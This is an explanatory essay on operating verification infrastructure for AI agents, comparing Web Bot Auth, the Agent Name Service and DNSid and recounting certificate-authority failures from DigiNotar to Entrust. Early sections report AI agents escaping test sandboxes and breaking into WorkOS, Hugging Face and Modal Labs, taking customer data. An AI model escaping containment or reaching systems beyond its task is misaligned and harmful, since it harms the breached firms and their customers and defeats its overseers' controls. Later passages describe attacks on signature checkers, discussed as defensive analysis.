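# Who Should Operate Verification Infrastructure for an Internet Full of AI Agents

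## What has to be verified, and who takes part

Verification infrastructure is the set of organisations, lists and cryptographic tools that websites, payment companies and ordinary people use to check claims made to them online. Browsers have used part of it for decades to confirm, for example, that a connection leads to the bank whose address the user typed. AI agents have made the work larger and harder. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal online for a person or an organisation. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers, it takes actions such as placing orders or logging in to other companies' systems. The company that runs an agent as a service is its agent provider. A website may now want to know whose agent is visiting, whether a person is behind a new account, and whether a photograph came from a camera. Private firms, nonprofit organisations and governments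 all do some of this checking already.

### The WorkOS intrusion

WorkOS, which sells login and identity software to other businesses, found out how hard it is to trace an agent that carries no identification. On 30 October 2026 its staff noticed an unusually high number of queries to its customer records and traced them to an internal tool that the sales teams used. *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the company's first public notice, dated 2 November, reported that the intruder had used an AI-assisted framework for breaking into systems, which automated the search for weaknesses, but WorkOS could not name the framework's owner. The notice also discussed the growing use of AI agents in real attacks. Two days later, Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, still counted the company among the victims of hackers.

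WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 6 November, explained what had happened. A security researcher had contacted the company after its first notice and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been testing an agent's cyberattack skills when it escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and reached WorkOS by accident. WorkOS's security team and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's timestamps and request details to the company's logs, so the attribution is solid. The agent had taken names, phone numbers, account histories and summaries of sales calls and customer conversations. WorkOS has only the researcher's word that nobody else saw this data and that no copy remains.

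In CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, Alan Wallace stresses that WorkOS did not find the agent's owner itself, and blames an agent that crossed a company boundary without identifying who was responsible for it. That is a fair account of the search, but it does not explain the break-in. WorkOS lists four faults of its own: the tool was reachable from the open internet, it accepted a guessable login secret that developers had meant only for local testing, it had no rate limit, and the company's monitoring missed the agent's first visit on 25 October. An identity scheme for agents would have fixed none of these. It might have put the researcher's name in the logs five days before anyone looked, but only if the agent had signed its requests, and a tool that accepted a guessable secret was unlikely to require a signature.

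### How much of the web's traffic is automated

Nearly all websites receive visits from machines, though few will meet an escaped hacking agent. The most quoted figures come from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites. More than 20% of the web sits behind its network, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by three of its staff, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) compiles data from Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics service. In its latest full quarter, July to September 2026, automated programs, or bots, sent 35.49% of all web requests, up from 30.13% a year earlier. The provisional figure for September alone is 36.15%.

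Much higher figures from the same network have also been published. PPC Land reported 57.4% for the week to 5 June 2026, and The Stack gave 60.5% around the time of Cloudflare's second-quarter results. The first, and probably the second, uses a narrower count, which Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* labels as the share of requests for HTML pages. A person's browser fetches the HTML document, the text file at the base of a web page, and then perhaps dozens of images, fonts and scripts, each with its own request. A bot often fetches only the document. People therefore make up a much larger share of all requests than of page requests, so both the lower and higher figures can be right. The page count is probably the better guide for a site that wants to know how many of its visits come from machines.

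Neither count covers the whole internet, although Weiss and colleagues write as if theirs did. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking bots, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told investors that he wants to charge agents a tiny fee for every request, so the company gains when bot traffic looks like a large problem. Most bots are not AI agents in the sense used here. Many are crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for training AI models. None of these figures measures the share of visits by agents that act for a particular person.

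### Three questions behind the word "verified"

Suppose a shop receives a kettle review that an AI agent posted from a customer's account, with a photo of the kettle in a kitchen. The shop can ask who is responsible for the agent, whether a person is behind the account, and where the photo came from. People confuse these questions because companies use the word "verified" for an answer to any of them.

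If the shop can prove that the agent belongs to a large, reputable provider, it knows whom to contact if the agent floods the site. It still doesn't know whether the account belongs to a customer or to the kettle's manufacturer, which may have opened three hundred accounts and used the same agent on each. A personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing who, would expose this if the shop allowed each person only one account. But the manufacturer could still pay a real person to upload an AI-generated picture. Provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed, could show that the picture was AI-generated, but not who posted it or whether that person ever owned the kettle. A review can also be dishonest even when the photograph is authentic, the reviewer is a real customer and the agent is well known.

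A second limit of verifying an agent's owner is that a known owner does not make an agent safe. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor that does not speak for the OECD, describes an agent developed by OpenAI that escaped its testing safeguards. It broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. With proof of ownership, the victims would have known that the agent was OpenAI's, but the proof would not have stopped the intrusion. A firm that admitted any agent from a famous laboratory would have been worse off for having the proof. Verification does give the relying firm a party to contact, block and, if necessary, sue.

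### One agent buys one kettle

A single purchase is the easiest way to follow how these checks work. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a report on the Black Friday weekend by Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, describes agents that fill the cart, enter the payment details and check out. Across the shops in Forter's network, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 season, a multiple that reflects how few they placed a year earlier as much as how many they place now. In the week of 23 November, 20% of agents' orders went through a commerce protocol, a standard set of messages for agents and shops. The others presumably went through checkout pages designed for people.

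Suppose a customer named Ana asks her agent to buy a $40 kettle. The shop receives an order that appears to come from a well-known agent provider. Until recently, it would have had little evidence of whether the order really did. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two old methods of checking. The shop could read the line of text in which a visiting program names itself, but any impostor can copy that text. It could also check the program's network address, but cloud companies share addresses among customers and reassign them.

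Cryptography offers a better method. The agent provider's software creates two long, mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which the provider keeps secret, and a public key, which the provider publishes. If the keys are long enough, nobody can practically work out the private key from the public one.

When the agent orders the kettle, the provider's software combines the text of the order with the private key to produce a signature, a string of characters that travels with the order. The shop feeds the order, the signature and the public key into a checking formula, which returns yes or no. A yes means somebody who held the private key signed this exact text. If a criminal changes $40 to $400 on the way, the check fails. A criminal could still copy the signed order and send it again, so signers usually include an expiry time in the text, and the shop refuses expired orders.

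The shop still has to know whose public key it has used, since an impostor can create a pair of keys and publish one under the provider's name. It can find out from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular website or body. Before signing, the authority tests the claim, for instance by asking the applicant to place a given file on the website. The shop checks the certificate with the authority's own public key, which its software already contains because the makers of browsers and operating systems ship a list of the authorities they trust, called the root store. The shop therefore has to trust the certificate authority and the software company that put it on the list, instead of thousands of strangers.

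None of this shows that Ana agreed to the purchase, but her bank can. She approves the spending in her banking app, and the bank signs a statement that this agent may spend up to $50 from her account before midnight. The bank is an issuer, an operator that checks a fact about someone or something and signs a statement of it. The signed statement is a credential, which its holder can show to others. The agent shows it to the shop, which is the relying party, the one that accepts or refuses. A certificate authority is a specialised issuer.

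The shop may also consult a registry, a maintained list that links names to keys, owners or permissions. It could find the agent provider's current public keys and an address for complaints there. Whoever keeps such a list decides who appears on it. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* includes a list of "verified" bots, and Cloudflare's staff manually approve services that follow the company's guidelines.

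Suppose a thief copies the agent provider's private key. The thief's signatures pass every check, because the formula tests only whether the signer had the key. Someone has to revoke the key, meaning cancel it before it expires, and every shop has to learn of the cancellation. Until a shop does, the thief can keep using the key there. Web Bot Auth, a current protocol by which bots sign their web requests, has no revocation step, as Rijo explains. A provider can only delete a stolen key from its published directory and wait for each website to refresh its stored copy.

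The purchase can also go wrong if the agent misreads Ana's request and buys a kettle for a camping stove, even when every signature is valid and the bank's permission is genuine.

### How operators fail, and what kinds there are

An operator is an organization that runs some part of a verification system. In Ana's purchase, the certificate authority, the bank and the registry keeper are operators. Anyone choosing an operator or judging a proposed one faces three main risks.

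Capture means that an operator's rules come to favor its owners, funders, members or rulers over those who depend on it. For example, if a company sells domain names (website addresses) and also writes the rules for naming agents, it has a reason to require a domain name for every agent, whether or not agents need one. Capture can happen without anyone breaking a rule, which makes it harder to spot than theft.

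Exclusion means that an operator refuses legitimate people or agents, or that they cannot enrol. According to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026), Cloudflare began blocking AI agents by default on pages with advertisements in September 2026, and the block caught tools that shoppers use to compare products. Sites that depend on advertising have an understandable reason to want this, since banner ads don't lead agents to buy anything, but shoppers are still refused for a reason unrelated to misconduct.

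Security fails when the system confirms something false or leaks what it holds. The thief with the copied key is an example of the first failure. WorkOS is a mild example of the second, since the agent reached sales and support records but not the login service that customers rely on. Even so, an identity company lost control of its customers' details through a tool unrelated to checking identities. Judging an operator's security therefore requires examining everything it stores, as well as its cryptography.

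Reducing one of these risks can increase another. If Ana's bank requires a passport and a face scan before issuing a credential, it makes fraud harder but excludes customers who have no passport.

The three kinds of operator differ in who can hold them accountable. Private firms such as Cloudflare answer to their owners, and their customers can leave if they have an alternative. Nonprofit bodies such as the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, answer to a board and often depend on money from the companies that use their work. Governments answer to courts and, in democracies, to voters, and only they can make enrolment compulsory.

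Real systems rarely have only one type of operator. The Agent Name Service, which gives agents names that others can check, began at GoDaddy, a seller of domain names, and became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026. CircleID reports that it has a technical steering committee and eleven named backers, including Cloudflare and the commercial certificate authority DigiCert. Because a company that sells names designed the system, knowing that its host is a nonprofit reveals very little about who will write the rules, keep the list of agents or remove agents from it.

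## Dividing the verification system into separate jobs

Verification consists of at least eight jobs, and an organisation that suits one may be a poor choice for another, so no single answer exists to the question of who should run it. A company that already carries a website's traffic can check a signature in a fraction of a second, but it is a poor judge of complaints about its own refusals. A government can provide a court to hear those complaints, but few people would want it to inspect every visit to every online shop. People who propose "a nonprofit" or "the state" as the operator usually have one job in mind, but their proposal would give that operator all the others too.

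| Job | What the holder does | Power the holder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Sets the format of names, keys and messages | Decides what everyone else must own or buy to take part |
| Checking identity | Tests whether an applicant's claim is true | Chooses what evidence counts, and so who cannot enrol |
| Issuing | Signs the credential or certificate | Can vouch for a falsehood, or charge for a signature, or withhold it |
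| Keeping the registry | Maintains the list that others consult | Can make an agent easy to find or practically invisible |
| Checking at the door | Tests an agent's credentials on arrival, then admits or refuses it | Has the last word on access, whatever the other operators decided |
| Auditing | Compares what the other operators did with the records | Can expose misconduct or keep quiet about it |
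| Removing offenders | Revokes keys, credentials or listings | Can shut down a business that depends on its agents |
| Hearing appeals | Reviews refusals and removals | Can overrule the other operators |

Some jobs belong together. In Ana's kettle purchase, her bank both checked her identity and issued the credential, which makes sense because a signer should know the facts it signs. Other combinations are riskier. An issuer that audits itself can hide its mistakes, and an operator that hears appeals against its own removals has little reason to reverse them. Separating jobs has drawbacks too, since more parties have to learn of a stolen key and each can blame another when something goes wrong. Separation is worthwhile mainly where one organization could otherwise cover up its own failure.

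Three current designs for identifying agents divide the jobs very differently.

### Web Bot Auth: agent providers publish their own keys

An agent provider can start using Web Bot Auth without anyone's permission. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current rules. Each signed request carries three extra headers, which are lines of text that a program sends before the request's content. The Signature header holds the signature. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, its expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. Signature-Agent gives a web address, normally on the provider's domain, that leads to the provider's key directory, a file of its public keys.

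When an agent arrives with an order for a kettle, the shop reads the address, downloads the directory, picks the key whose fingerprint matches and runs the check. It keeps a copy of the directory so that the provider's next request needs no download. The agent's identity is the address rather than the key, so websites still recognize a provider that replaces an old key.

The signature may protect less than Ana would expect. In her purchase the provider signed the whole order, but Web Bot Auth requires little more than a signature over the domain name of the site the agent is visiting. Until such a minimal signature expires, anyone who copies it could attach it to any other request to the same shop, including a different order. The provider can prevent this by also signing a fingerprint of the order. Meunier and Major leave that optional, since most automated requests only fetch pages and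 have no content to protect. A shop that takes orders from agents should require it.

Meunier and Major also recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo, because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before. Expiry does much less against a stolen key. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only measure that works faster than waiting for websites to refresh their copies of the directory, but until those copies are refreshed, a thief can keep signing new requests with new expiry times. With Meunier and Major's sample directory, that can take a day.

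A valid signature ties a request to an address. As Meunier and Major acknowledge, it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. The design is meant for honest providers that want websites to recognise them, and it does almost nothing to check identity.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical rules, is developing the standard. Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025. The IETF chartered a working group that October, and the group adopted the text, which has one author from Cloudflare and one from Google, on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft that can change, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless renewed. Companies are already using it. Rijo reports that Cloudflare has accepted these signatures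 in its bot programme since July 2025 and that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google is more cautious. It signs only some requests, calls its implementation experimental and advises websites to keep network-address checks as their default.

### The Agent Name Service: one authority registers, a log records

The Agent Name Service gives each agent a name that contains its software version and domain, such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) motivates the design with two dangers. In the first, a company's payment agent is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, but an attacker has set up a similar domain with a valid certificate. In the second, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes the model inside its agent.

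An agent provider registers by applying to a registration authority, an operator that checks applications before anyone signs a certificate. The application contains the provider's domain, a version number, an address where the agent can be reached and a certificate request. The authority tests whether the provider controls the domain, for instance by asking it to add a specific entry to its records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the worldwide directory that turns domain names into network addresses.

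The registration authority then arranges two certificates. A public certificate authority signs an ordinary website certificate for the domain. A private one signs an identity certificate for the exact versioned name, because industry rules bar public authorities from signing such names. Finally, the registration authority records the registration in a transparency log, a list whose keeper can add entries but cannot alter old ones without leaving evidence.

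The log's software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every entry. It hashes those fingerprints in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one root hash remains. Any change to an old entry changes the root, so someone who saved yesterday's root can detect the tampering. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data.

A basic registration prevents neither danger. The attacker owns the look-alike domain, so it passes the domain test and can register its own agent. The payment agent could tell the attacker from the supplier if it already knew the supplier's real domain, or if the supplier's registration included a verified Legal Entity Identifier, a code for a particular organisation, but that field is optional. The log proves which version a provider declared and when, but not which software is running. If a supplier changes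 its model without registering the change, its record still looks clean. Courtney and colleagues list proofs about running software as future work.

The design deliberately separates several jobs. Besides the registration authority and the log operator, it has competing discovery services that build searchable lists of agents, services that score agents' trustworthiness, and clients that verify for themselves. Any organisation may take any of these roles. The paper nevertheless describes the registration authority and the log as two "chokepoints", and the design allows one company to run both, along with the private certificate authority. Under this design, that company could check identity, issue certificates, keep the registry, keep the log that others audit, and remove offenders.

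Courtney and colleagues recognise that such a company could forge entries. Their main remedy is to also publish the log's root hash on an outside ledger. This would stop the company from rewriting the log's history, but a registration that was false when it entered the log would remain permanently and verifiably recorded.

Courtney and colleagues' removal procedure is more careful. Outside monitors compare an agent's published records with the log, but they can only report what they find. The registration authority may not act on a single monitor's report, and it must recheck the evidence before suppressing an agent, which removes the agent from the search lists. This protects a provider from one malicious complaint but causes some delay. Revocation, unlike suppression, is permanent, yet Courtney and colleagues name no body to which a revoked provider could appeal. They left dispute arbitration,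 fees and the allocation of names to a later paper on governance.

The specification now consists of seven documents under a steering committee at the Linux Foundation, whose November 2026 summary covers topics from naming to log auditing and agent-to-agent authentication. The summary does not cover fees or disputes.

The code has also been a weak point. CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June 2026 found mock cryptography in the reference implementation, the sample code that shows developers how a design should work. Mock cryptography imitates signing and checking without providing their protection. This is normal in a demonstration but dangerous in a live system, where an agent could appear verified without any proof.

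The review's finding applies to the sample code and is only weak evidence about the design. According to the Agent Name Service website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, developers can now run a reference registration authority, a log and an offline verifier, though the specifications are still drafts. GoDaddy runs its own implementation of the standard, a registry called Agent Identity. A firm that plans to rely on any of these should ask who has independently tested the code it will use.

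### DNSid: the owner signs for itself

DNSid has the narrower purpose of showing who is accountable for an agent, both today and months after the agent has shut down. *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) proposes that the owner publish one signed DNS entry under the agent's domain name. The entry names the owner's domain, gives web addresses for the owner's public key, the agent's public key and a page with the agent's current status, and points to a log of the agent's history.

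A website that meets the agent reads the entry, downloads the owner's key from the owner's domain and checks the signature. It then finds the agent's first event in the log, which the owner and the agent must both have signed, so that nobody can falsely attribute an agent to a company that never accepted it. Finally, it opens the status page. Verification fails if the status is anything other than "active", and the result is undetermined if the page does not load.

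The log matters most in an investigation. Suppose an agent signs a financial report in March, and its owner retires it and sells the domain in June. The keys on the live website are gone or belong to somebody else, but an auditor can still learn from the log who was accountable in March and which key was valid then, a history that Web Bot Auth doesn't keep.

Under DNSid, an agent's owner does most of the jobs. The owner chooses the log, which may be private, and in Ihsanullah's sample entries the log is on the owner's own domain. The owner also declares the agent's status on the status page, and DNSid does not enforce revocation. An owner can therefore keep listing an agent as active while it abuses websites, and each website has to notice and refuse the agent on its own.

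Accountability also ends at a domain name, which may not reveal a person or a company. Finding out who registered it may require a legal process or the cooperation of the firm that sold the name. Ihsanullah intends this to protect privacy. When a platform runs agents for its users, the platform counts as the accountable party, so a shop would learn the domain name of Ana's agent provider but nothing about Ana.

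DNSid also shows how a company can benefit from a standard it writes. It comes from Identity Digital, a firm that runs domain-name registries (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*). Ihsanullah writes that accountability and privacy are strongest when every agent has a separately registered domain. Separate domains do keep one agent's records and reputation apart from another's, but registering them would also mean many more domain sales. Customers can decline the advice, since the design lets companies use a domain they already own, but they should take Identity Digital's financial interest into account.

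The firm has submitted its design to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, as Constantin says, but anyone may submit a draft there, and a submission carries no endorsement. No IETF working group has adopted the draft, which expires on 31 December 2026.

### Who holds each job

| Job | Web Bot Auth | Agent Name Service | DNSid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | IETF working group, with authors from Cloudflare and Google | Steering committee at the Linux Foundation | An author at Identity Digital |
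| Checking identity | Nobody, beyond control of a web address | Registration authority, which tests control of a domain | Nobody, beyond control of a domain |
| Issuing | Agent provider, for itself | Public and private certificate authorities | Owner, for itself |
| Keeping the registry | Agent provider for its keys; anyone for lists of providers | Registration authority; discovery services for search | Owner, in its DNS records |
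| Checking at the door | Website, or the company that carries its traffic | Website or other agent | Website or other agent |
| Auditing | Nobody | Log operator and outside monitors | Whoever can read the log that the owner chose |
| Removing offenders | Provider deletes keys; each website blocks for itself | Registration authority | Owner changes the status; each website blocks for itself |
| Hearing appeals | Nobody | Nobody yet | Nobody, except in disputes over the domain name |

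No design includes a body to hear appeals when an agent is refused or removed. The engineers who write message formats can't reasonably be expected to set up a tribunal. Appeals therefore go to the support desk of the company that refused or removed the agent, which is the least likely to find that the company was wrong.

Removal involves a trade-off between speed and the concentration of power. Courtney and colleagues set a target of under five minutes for a revoked identity certificate to appear in the revocation records, compared with up to a day for a deleted key in Web Bot Auth's sample directory. The registration authority can act that fast because it alone decides for everyone, but if it removes the wrong agent, the mistake spreads just as quickly.

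### Central, company-run and distributed registries

Surveys of agent registries in 2025 sorted them into central, company-run and distributed systems. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, is a central list. Microsoft runs Entra Agent ID, a directory for its business customers. AGNTCY's directory spreads its records over many machines.

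A central registry gives shops one list to check, and a removal takes effect for everyone who uses it, but a provider it wrongly refuses has nowhere else to register. A company that runs its own registry knows its customers and can hold them to a contract, but its commercial interests shape the list, and outsiders cannot easily find out why an agent is missing. In a distributed registry, no one can remove a provider everywhere, which protects honest providers but also fraudsters. A shop may also struggle to tell an honest newcomer from an impostor.

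These labels fit less well now, because the newer designs distribute some jobs and centralise others. Many of them also build on the DNS instead of creating a new directory. In March, *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026) proposed a DNS entry that tells programs where to reach a domain's agent. Infoblox (2026) backs another DNS-based design, DNS-AID, as a companion to the Agent Name Service, and DNSid followed in June.

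Owners who publish their own entries don't depend on whoever runs a central list, but they still depend on the domain industry. Ihsanullah points out that the operators of top-level domains, such as .com, hold cryptographic keys that rank above the owner's and could in principle alter the owner's records. In all three designs, a domain seller that suspends a name would eventually disable the agent's identity.

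Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a registry that is just a text file of addresses, each leading to a provider's key directory. Anyone can write such a file and host it on an ordinary server or send it by email. A website can import several, so a shop could combine a university's list of research crawlers with a trade association's list of shopping agents. Because the website downloads the keys from the providers, whoever maintains the list can omit a provider but cannot attach a false key to its address.

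Existing registries have also begun to accept identities from elsewhere. AGNTCY's directory can now verify Agent Name Service identities, according to the Linux Foundation. An agent registered with a central authority can therefore also appear in a distributed search.

### What an open standard leaves concentrated

Courtney and colleagues expect openness to produce a federated market in which any organisation can run a registration authority, a log or a search service. Cloudflare's engineers likewise wanted lists that would not lock in small websites. One way to test these hopes is to ask what would have to change if the organisation now doing each job left.

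Web Bot Auth does well on this test for keys. A provider publishes its keys in one directory that every checker can read. Rijo names Vercel, Shopify and Stytch among the companies that have added support. If any of them dropped out, the provider could keep using the same keys.

Checking at the door does worse. In most deployments the website leaves it to a proxy, a company whose machines receive the traffic first, because the proxy can download each provider's keys once and reuse them for thousands of sites. Checking is also hard to do safely, because the visiting agent chooses the address from which the checker downloads keys. An attacker can therefore direct the checker to an enormous file, a server that never finishes answering or a machine inside the website's own network.

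A subtler attack works against checkers that store keys without recording which address each came from. An impostor first publishes a key at its own address and lets the checker save it. It then sends a request that names a famous provider's address but is signed with the saved key. The checker accepts the signature and credits the request to the famous provider, which cannot detect this because nobody contacted its directory. Meunier and Major forbid this shortcut, but a small shop has to trust that its software follows the rule.

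After verifying a signature, the shop still has to decide whether to admit the agent. Web Bot Auth leaves that decision entirely to the website and provides no way for one site to share its assessment of an agent with another. Few small shops can investigate thousands of unfamiliar providers, so they have good reason to rely on the judgement of a company that sees much more traffic. Cloudflare requires providers to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified, but the open protocol does not require registration. A shop that leaves Cloudflare can still check the same signatures, but it has to replace Cloudflare's judgement of each agent, and a provider that Cloudflare approved has to get the next company's approval separately.

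The Agent Name Service could stay concentrated at registration instead. A client accepts an identity certificate only if it already holds the root certificate of the private authority that signed it, much as a browser relies on its root store. In the early phase, with a single registration authority, the service's developer kit installs that authority's root. Anyone may start a second authority, but clients will reject its certificates unless they have added its root. Courtney and colleagues plan a federation registry that would distribute the roots of all compliant authorities. Whoever runs that registry will decide which authorities are compliant, and so which competitors can enter the market.

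## Catching and removing a failed operator: website certificates

Browser and operating system makers keep the root stores, so they decide whose signatures count for websites. The Agent Name Service's planned federation registry would play the same role for agents. Private companies have issued most website certificates since the mid-1990s, which makes this the longest trial of privately run verification at internet scale. Its failures are well documented because browser makers and certificate authorities argue about them on public mailing lists.

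### Every authority can vouch for every site

An authority in a root store can sign a certificate for any website. Browsers will therefore accept a certificate for a bank's address from any authority on the list, however carefully the bank chose its own. The bank can publish a DNS entry, known as a CAA record, that names the authorities allowed to sign for it. Honest authorities check that record before signing, but a thief with an authority's key can ignore it.

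A false certificate is of little use unless the attacker can also steer the victim's connection to the wrong machine, which is easiest for whoever controls the network, such as a telephone company or a government.

Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities, each has a 0.5% chance of a serious failure in any year, and the failures are independent. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has a good estimate of the real rate. The chance that all 100 get through a year without a serious failure is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. Over ten years, that chance exceeds 99%.

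Cutting the list to 50 authorities would lower the yearly chance to about 22%. Keeping all 100 and halving the risk at each would have the same effect. The weakest assumption is that authorities fail independently, because attackers look for the worst-run authority and authorities sometimes vouch for one another. In *Mozilla News* in March 2026, Wilson (2026) counted 70 root certificates that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, trusts for both websites and email. Fewer companies are involved, because one company can own several roots. But each root can delegate its power to intermediates, subordinate authorities that do the daily signing.

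### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, also issued certificates for the Dutch government's services. *Operation Black Tulip* (l33tdawg, 2011), a summary of the first investigation, dates the break-in to 17 June 2011 and says DigiNotar noticed an incident two days later but seems to have done nothing about it. *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says* (International Business Times) says the company detected an intrusion into the certificate systems themselves on 19 July. By either account, DigiNotar knew of a problem weeks before the public did.

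The intruder created 531 false certificates, including one that covered every google.com address, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. Up to 300,000 Iranian users may have been exposed. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT estimated this by counting the internet addresses from which browsers had asked DigiNotar's server whether the Google certificate was still valid. Nobody knows how many mailboxes the eavesdroppers read. *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, put the eavesdropping at two months, but the server's records show heavy use of the certificate only from early August, so one month may be more accurate.

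An Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser, rather than DigiNotar or its auditors, raised the alarm by asking about a warning on a Google help forum. Google had written the keys of its own sites into Chrome, so Chrome rejected a false certificate that other browsers accepted. The certificate became public knowledge on the evening of 29 August, ten weeks after the break-in, and DigiNotar revoked it that night, according to Fox-IT's interim report (Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*).

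Google, Microsoft and Mozilla then stopped trusting everything DigiNotar had issued, which ended its business (IEEE Spectrum, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*). The Dutch government took over running the company's systems and asked Microsoft to delay its block in the Netherlands by a week, because public services still depended on the certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September. Fox-IT gave the interior ministry its full account, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a year later. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* quotes Fox-IT's finding that several traces pointed independently to a perpetrator in Iran.

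### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar could hide its false certificates because nobody outside the company had a list of what it had signed. Google engineers published a remedy in 2013, Certificate Transparency, which puts every certificate on public record. It works as follows when the kettle shop orders a certificate:

1. The authority prepares a draft of the certificate and sends it to several public logs, which different organisations run.
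2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, traditionally 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate and delivers it to the shop.
4. A customer's browser checks that the timestamps come from logs it recognises, and rejects the certificate if they are missing.
5. The shop, or a monitoring service it hires, searches the logs for its own name. If it finds a certificate it never ordered, it complains to the authority and the browser makers.

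The logs use the tree of hashes that the Agent Name Service later adopted, so a log operator cannot quietly delete an entry. An operator could still issue a timestamp and never add the certificate, which is why Chrome requires timestamps from at least two log operators.

An attacker therefore can't use a false certificate in browsers without logging it, which makes it visible to the company it impersonates, as the web developer Jxck (2026) explains in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか*. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since April 2018, Safari since later that year and Firefox since 2025. Logging doesn't stop an authority from signing a false certificate, and it helps only site owners who check the logs.

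### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

In September 2015, before browsers had made the logs compulsory, Google's staff used them to find a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had signed it under its Thawte brand in what it described as an internal test. Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates. Google's staff quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec searched again and found 164 for other people's domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

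In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Symantec had let outside partner firms approve certificates with little supervision, and Google's engineers concluded that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to 127, counting only those with a proven fault. Google counted the certificates that nobody could vouch for any longer, which is the more relevant number for a browser.

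Chrome stopped trusting the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, three years after the first discovery. Symantec did not suffer much, since it sold the business to DigiCert, a competitor, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert. Website owners had to replace their certificates, and many were slow to do so. Mozilla postponed its last step because more than 1% of the million most popular sites still used Symantec certificates.

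### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, although nobody had shown that an attacker had misused one. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) set the cut-off for November of that year. Google's complaint, reproduced in *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*, was six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. On the day of the announcement, Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events behind the decision had "no security implications" (Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*).

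Wilkinson had a point, since much of the dispute was over certificates with harmless formal defects that Entrust was slow to revoke. But Google's position is stronger, because dangerous failures are rare, and how an authority handles harmless mistakes is the best available evidence of how it would handle a dangerous one.

Browser makers had also learned to remove an authority with less disruption. Timestamps from the transparency logs show when a certificate was issued, so a browser can keep accepting an authority's old certificates while refusing new ones. DigiCert, which was trying to win Entrust's customers, listed the cut-off dates as 11 November 2024 for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. Site owners could keep their existing certificates until they expired and then buy from another authority. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another authority,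 in early 2025.

Chrome used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Certificates issued before August 2025 stayed valid. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* gives the reason as patterns of concerning behaviour. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) says an authority must bring Chrome's users more value than risk, and Google judges both.

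### October 2026: hijacked country domains

Attackers can also get false certificates from authorities that do nothing wrong. In the autumn of 2026 they took over the registries for .gh, .sl and .as, the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. Whoever controls a registry can redirect any name under it, so the attackers could pass the usual test of domain control. *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they obtained 12 certificates for Google and YouTube addresses. The issuers were Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, and ZeroSSL (Fadda, *Certificati veri per domini falsi*, 2026).

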